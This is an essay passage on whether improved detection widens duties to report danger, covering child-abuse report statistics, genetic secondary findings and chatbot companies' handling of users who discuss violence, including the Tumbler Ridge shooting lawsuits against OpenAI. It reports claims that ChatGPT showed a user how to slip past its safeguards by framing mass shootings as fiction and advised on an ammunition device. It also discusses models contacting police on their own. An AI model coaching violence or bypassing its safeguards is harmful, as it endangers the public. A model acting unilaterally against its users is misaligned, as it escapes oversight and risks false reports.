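Reports fell by 15.7 million between 2023 and 2024. The campaign group Fight the New Drug relays NCMEC's warning that the fall does not mean less harm and reflects changes in reporting. One change is a new option called bundling, which lets a company send a single report when thousands of people share the same viral video. The 20.5 million reports from 2024 covered about 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the fall, or a little over half.

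That leaves a fall of about seven million incidents, and encryption probably explains a good part of it. In December 2023 Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger, so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Meta can no longer compare the pictures in those messages with a list of hashes, although it can still learn about abuse when a user reports it. Meta's services had sent more than four-fifths of all reports in 2023, so even a modest loss of visibility would affect the total. Nobody can count the exact effect, because there is no record of images that a company never sees. Some of the fall may come from other changes in what companies look for. Encryption may also have hidden more than seven million incidents, if reports from elsewhere rose.

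Encryption removes both the duty and the information that could trigger it. A company could draw conclusions from an unread archive if it tried, but not from messages it can't decrypt. Encrypting messages to protect users' privacy isn't wilful blindness, but it shows that an agent can come to know less even as its computers improve.

The small rise in 2025 came from 1.1 million reports that Amazon's AI division sent about possible abuse material in data for training AI models. Without those reports, the total would have fallen slightly. None of them contained information that could help identify an offender or a victim, so the rise had little to do with finding more children in danger.

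Congress had also widened the duty itself through the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking by 323 per cent. NCMEC had warned for years that traffickers were openly using the internet, and it attributes much of the new visibility to the law. These duties grew because legislators added to the list of things companies must report, whereas under the growth argument duties should grow without such a decision.

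### Unexpected genetic findings

In genetics, people have argued for years over whether a duty to disclose implies a duty to look. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears introduce the question in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* (2020) with a hypothetical patient, Joseph, who has a kidney disease. He joins a study that will sequence his DNA to find the cause. The researchers agree to tell him about any other serious genetic risk they notice. Joseph also asks them to check his genes for a particular heart condition, but they refuse because that is outside the study.

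In genetics, an unsolicited or incidental finding is a risk that researchers notice by chance, and a secondary finding is one they deliberately look for. Koplin and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that researchers must disclose an unsolicited finding if it points to a serious condition that is preventable or treatable. In 2020, Australia's national guidelines required researchers to return some unsolicited findings but did not require them to look beyond their research question. Every such finding is an inferred danger, because a person who carries a genetic variant may feel well and never fall ill.

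In interviews for *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* (2017), many researchers who worked with medical images did not think it was their job to look for signs of unrelated disease. A biobank director said that an alert researcher would notice such a sign, but that "you can't blame him if he's not alert".

Cheap sequencing has made the division harder to maintain. A laboratory that tests a single kidney gene cannot find a heart condition by chance, because it has no data about the heart genes. But the price of sequencing a whole human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, so it is often practical to sequence all of it. Joseph's file then already contains the heart variant, and whether the researchers notice it may depend on how they set the software that filters his results. They will find it by chance if the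 filter shows every harmful variant, but not if it shows only kidney genes. When they choose what looks like a technical setting, the researchers are also deciding what to know about Joseph.

Koplin and colleagues argue that if the duty of easy rescue requires researchers to disclose findings, it can also require them to look for them. In their first example, you see someone drowning in a river and have a 50 per cent chance of reaching them with a life preserver. In their second, you hear a cry from a river. There is a 50 per cent chance that it is a prank, and you can find out by taking a short walk to the bridge. If someone is there, you are sure to save them. Both examples give you an even chance of saving a life, and they think you must act in both.

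A critic can reply that the cry is a reason to suspect that a particular person is in danger, whereas Joseph's researchers have no reason to suspect a problem with his heart. Koplin and colleagues answer that everyone has some chance of carrying a dangerous variant. They cite an estimate that 1.7 per cent of people, or about one in 60, carry such a variant in a list of 56 genes, and argue that anyone who could push a button with a one-in-60 chance of saving a life ought to push it.

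The button makes Koplin and colleagues' case look easier than it is, because checking a genome still takes work. In a study of 10,000 people, about 170 would carry a variant on the list. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each genome, the search would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten hours for each carrier found. If software cut the check to six seconds, the search would take about six minutes for each carrier. Koplin and colleagues accept that in 2020 the cost, including interpretation and genetic counselling, was probably still too high for researchers to have a duty to look, but they expect researchers to acquire that duty as the cost falls. On their argument, then, greater ability does expand researchers' duties, by adding a duty to look.

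They may also be too confident about the benefits. As they acknowledge, most of what geneticists know about these variants comes from people who are already ill, so the risk to a healthy carrier may be much lower. A woman might have her ovaries removed because of a variant that scientists later reclassify as harmless. They respond that researchers should look only for findings that researchers would have to disclose anyway. This keeps the duty to look consistent with the duty to disclose, but it does not show how many findings are worth disclosing.

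Others would limit the duty to what researchers happen to learn. On one account, researchers owe participants help because the participants have given up some of their privacy, so searching further would only deepen the intrusion. Koplin and colleagues reply that researchers also have the same duty of rescue as everyone else. They admit the surprising implication that a stranger could then bring in their own genetic data and ask for a search too, but they expect the extra cost and the poor quality of most such data to rule this out in practice.

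Another critic, Garrett, thinks the health system should do the searching and researchers should often design studies to produce fewer unsolicited findings. There is a good case for the first proposal, because searching only people who happen to join studies is an inefficient and unfair way to screen a population. The second is harder to defend while no health system does this searching, because participants lose a chance of help and gain at most some privacy.

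For patients, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, a professional body, took a different approach. In 2013 it recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes for any medical reason also check 56 specific genes linked to serious, treatable conditions. A year later, after criticism, it advised letting patients opt out. By 2025 the list had grown to 84 genes. The recommendation does not cover research. *From Genetics to Genomics* (2020) describes the question of researchers' duties as still evolving.

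### Growth or a new trigger

| Who has the duty | What triggers it now | Does indirect information count? | Is there a duty to watch? | What changed as detection improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' masters | Information from any source that people are in distress | Yes, though a master's own inferences are a harder case | Only to listen for distress calls | "Signal" became "information", probably for other reasons |
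| Coastal authorities | Information that someone is, or appears to be, in distress | Yes | Yes, through rescue services | Planes found boats that had not called for help, and governments disputed what counts as distress |
| US intelligence agencies | Credible and specific information about an impending threat | Yes | No | The trigger stayed the same, and Congress added notices and records |
| US online companies | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Yes, if the facts make the offence apparent | No | Matching multiplied reports, Congress added offences, and encryption hid some material |
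| Genetic researchers | Noticing a serious risk that someone can act on | Yes, since a variant is only evidence of risk | Usually not | Whole genomes made looking much easier, and some ethicists proposed a duty to look |
| Clinical laboratories in the US | Sequencing a patient's genes | Yes | Yes, for a fixed list, under professional guidance | The ACMG created the list and lengthened it |

The online companies provide the best evidence for the growth argument. The number of reports more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, before Congress had added the new offences and without any requirement to search. But the companies mostly learned of the material by choosing to look for it. Their experience therefore supports the claim that more knowledge brings more duties, but gives much less support to premise 2, that a capable agent learns of dangers without looking.

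Directive 191 fits premise 2 better, because the agencies come across threats while spying for other purposes. It also supports premise 3, since an intercepted conversation can trigger the duty just as a direct sighting can. The secrecy that protected the agencies in the Khashoggi case also makes it hard to tell whether they give more warnings as they learn of more threats.

The ACMG's list is the clearest case of an institution changing what triggers a duty. Laboratories could already sequence more genes than they had been asked to examine, and the ACMG responded with a limited duty to check some of the others. The REPORT Act also changed what triggers a duty, but it expanded what companies must report without requiring them to search. In the Mediterranean, the written rule already covers information from the air, and governments have resisted the growth of their duty by disputing which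 boats are in distress and by withdrawing ships.

Changing what triggers a duty can make the duty easier to meet. A laboratory that must disclose whatever it notices has a duty that grows whenever its software improves, whereas one that follows the ACMG's list must check 84 genes but need not check the other 20,000 or so.

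## Chatbot companies that detect signs of violence

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but chatbot companies have largely set their own rules for users who write about killing people. These companies resemble the agent in the growth argument more closely than most organisations do, because their systems must process whatever users type in order to answer, and some users type things they tell nobody else. A mass shooting in Canada in 2026 led to dozens of lawsuits over what one of these companies knew and whether it should have called the police.

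### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

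According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI on 2 September. They claim that the company's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation. They say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision.

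Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports that OpenAI denies that Lehane's team blocked a referral. Neither denial settles whether reviewers recommended a referral or whether someone else overruled them. According to The Logic, the *Wall Street Journal* found that employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, which is consistent with both accounts.

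Families and victims filed seven suits in April, and the September filings brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia are better placed to hear them (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province nevertheless filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, because OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

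On 3 December Judge Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the conversations secret. News coverage up to 5 December recorded no ruling on the motions to dismiss, and no court had tested the claim about the veto.

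### What OpenAI knew

The parcel company with Ruth's unread note could plausibly say that it did not know she had fallen, but OpenAI can't say the same about Van Rootselaar's messages. It had built its classifier to sort conversations by risk and raise alarms, and this alarm reached reviewers whose job was to decide what to do about it. The company therefore had actual knowledge of what the reviewers read, even if no executive saw it and even without the collective knowledge doctrine. Leaders may be more to blame if they vetoed a referral, but the company had this knowledge either way.

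The dispute is mostly about whether the messages revealed only a risk that she would hurt someone, a plan, or a plan with a likely victim. OpenAI's account implies that its reviewers saw a risk. The plaintiffs say the company knew she was planning the attack. The conversations may help to settle this, though readers who know what she did later will find it hard to judge how the messages looked in June 2025.

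In a Florida case, OpenAI had stronger evidence because the user had described a plan, a victim and a date. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went, and he described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI told the FBI, the police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. However, his lawyer later said that he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought.

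Whether the company can name the victim may matter less in these cases. Uma had to reach the people in danger, so she could not help forty unidentified customers without ringing all 40,000. When the danger comes from a user, the police can visit the user. The children at the school were at most statistical victims in June 2025, but OpenAI had an account it could have reported.

British Columbia argues that acting would also have been easy. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". The call would have taken little effort, since employees had already reviewed the account. Whether it would have prevented the shooting depends on what the police could have done about a person who had not yet attacked anyone, and on whether that would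 still have made a difference eight months later.

OpenAI may also have been more than a bystander. The Canadian Press cites reports in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made. If those reports are right, OpenAI's product was adding to the danger, which gave the company a reason to act that was separate from the duty of easy rescue. A verdict against it would then be weak evidence that a company which learned of the same plan without contributing to it would have to report it.

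### When companies call the police

In 2025 OpenAI described reporting as optional. Gizmodo reported that the company's reviewers could tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI's policy on police requests (2025) said that it "may" disclose data to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. By February 2026 the company said that it did report such cases, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* gives the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

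O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria several months earlier. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find an imminent risk. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, kept the words "imminent and credible" along with the looser criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

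O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. This matters for the growth argument because the messages in that account have not changed. The company would act differently because it has changed its threshold, not because it has learned more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The word "imminent" still excludes some relevant dangers. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so reviewers who read "imminent" strictly could have applied the rule correctly and still missed her. US intelligence agencies, by contrast, can treat a threat as impending when it is months away.

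OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police over violence between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year, which is about 300 times as many per quarter. The law requires reports of such material, and a match with a known image is much better evidence than an angry message, so the gap doesn't show that the company is ignoring threats. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether referrals rose, or whether a rise came from better detection or a lower threshold.

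OpenAI has also added responses that fall short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. These steps suit cases where the evidence is too weak to justify a police visit. Closing an account alone does less for potential victims. Van Rootselaar continued on another account, and OpenAI failed to recognise her.

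Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, handles threats in a similar way. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida case in which the company's software flagged the conversations of a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such referrals in six weeks, this one and another over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa notes that the company has published no threshold for either.

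### Bills that might require reports

Legislators have mostly focused on measures other than reporting users to the police. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sort the requirements in US chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and harm prevention, but police reporting is not a separate group. California's proposed PAUSE Act comes closer, because it covers statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm other people as well as oneself. But the response described in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill starts with what the chatbot displays to the user.

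Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, and a new commission could inspect and fine them. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* criticizes the bill because it leaves the rules on when a company should contact the police to later regulations. If so, the bill itself contains no duty to report, but those regulations could create one.

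*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a statute that would require companies to report serious threats. It concedes that such a law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it is unclear whether a threat is credible and imminent. That is a large concession, because a company hardly needs a statute to know what to do when a man has named his victim and the month. The hard cases depend on whether a threat meets the threshold for reporting, and if a law repeated OpenAI's wording, the company's reviewers would still have to make that decision.

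### Whether companies should have to report

The duty of easy rescue supports a duty to report, because the company knows someone may die and a call takes minutes. This argument does not require near certainty. Suppose reviewers think there is one chance in 100 that a user will carry out an attack that would kill eight people, and that the police, if called, would prevent one such attack in ten. On average, 125 such calls would save one life, which most people would think worth the effort.

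However, the calls also lead to 125 police visits, nearly all to people who were never going to attack anyone. If one visit in 100 ends with somebody hurt, there is slightly more than one injury for each life saved. *Closing the Reporting Gap* acknowledges that the arrival of police can frighten people and make a situation worse, and proposes that experts screen conversations first. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones, but they suggest that a threshold well below near certainty could be justified if visits rarely go wrong.

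A report can be a heavy burden on the person reported even if it leads to no injury. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the police arrested after OpenAI passed on messages in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show that he was writing a story or that the chatbot was encouraging him, or they might strengthen the case against him. Investigators need them in any of these cases, so a duty to report should include a duty to send enough of the conversation for someone else to judge it.

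Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects mainly on privacy grounds. He argues that a low reporting threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the standard would presumably spread to emails, text messages and files stored online. He wants companies to publish their thresholds and the number of reports they make. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, also opposes relying on reports of private conversations and wants rules on how companies design chatbots.

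Geist's worry is strongest as an objection to a duty to monitor users. OpenAI had already read Van Rootselaar's messages, so a phone call would have intruded somewhat further on her privacy but would not have required any new monitoring. His proposal also does nothing for potential victims until somebody decides what the published threshold should be. Still, he is right that nobody can sensibly debate a threshold that companies keep secret.

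Users may also stop confiding in chatbots if they hear of arrests like that of the woman in Florida, who had used Claude like a "diary", according to the local sheriff. If a chatbot often talks people out of violence, losing those conversations could do more harm than reporting prevents, as with the confidential helpline. But the helpline's volunteers were good at helping. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar, as her victims' families believe, there was less to lose by discouraging conversations like hers. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would stop confiding for fear of being reported, or whether they would find better help elsewhere.

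The most awkward objection to making the duty depend on actual knowledge is that it rewards companies for detecting less. Niki Sharma, who was British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, stressed that the conversation was alarming enough to trigger a review by OpenAI's employees. A company with no classifier and no reviewers would have had no such review for her to cite, and could have saved the reviewers' wages.

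As with the parcel company's log, a ban on switching off detection to escape the duty to report would not affect a company that never installed any. Liability for constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known, would affect it, but only by imposing a duty to watch. Chatbot companies are unusual in that this duty may be a modest burden, because they already process every message and most have their own reasons to look for people misusing their products. For them, choosing between a duty to report and a duty to watch largely means deciding how much human review to pay for and how much privacy to give up.

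### Whether the model should act

In all these cases, people at a company decide whether to raise the alarm. A separate question is whether the model that answers the user should act by itself. The model is the first system to process a threat, and if it had access to email or a telephone, it could alert someone while the user was still typing. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have duties at all, but companies still have to decide how their models will behave.

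One reason OpenAI gives for involving people is that automated systems may detect a warning sign without fully capturing what the user meant. Trained reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and at the user's behaviour over time. Even rare mistakes would also add up at scale, since a model that wrongly called the police in one conversation in a million would make 1,000 false reports for every billion conversations. A malicious user could also pose as an enemy, type out a murder plan and get the model to send the police to the enemy's door. Better judgement would reduce misunderstandings and mistaken reports, but it would not fully solve the problem of impersonation, because the model has few ways to check who is typing.

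Both companies have published rules on this. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from intervening against harms that Claude hasn't been asked to address, and says Claude's role should limit such intervention in many ways. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission after trying all other options. For now it wants Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very damaging, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude should still direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business using it has given other instructions.

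The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, was similar. A model must not make enforcing the law or morality a goal of its own, and OpenAI gives whistleblowing as an example. If somebody seems to be in imminent danger, the model should try to calm the situation, offer safety information or encourage the user to get professional help, even if the user has not asked. It should never threaten to report the user.

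Under both companies' rules, a model may respond to a danger by talking to the user, but it should not bypass the user and contact the police. Anthropic's restriction is less firm, because its main reasons concern present conditions and would weaken as models improve and police forces learn to handle reports from them. OpenAI's rule concerns which goals a model may have, so better judgement alone would not change it.

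Under these restrictions, a model's duties do not grow automatically with its knowledge. However many dangers it can infer, it can avert only those that a conversation can avert, so premise 4 of the growth argument fails for most of the rest. The company chose this limit, much as the rescuer chose to handcuff himself to the tree. That choice is defensible while the company keeps another way of getting help, such as a classifier that alerts trained reviewers who are willing to call the police. A company that forbade its model to raise the alarm and employed nobody else to do it would have much less of an excuse.
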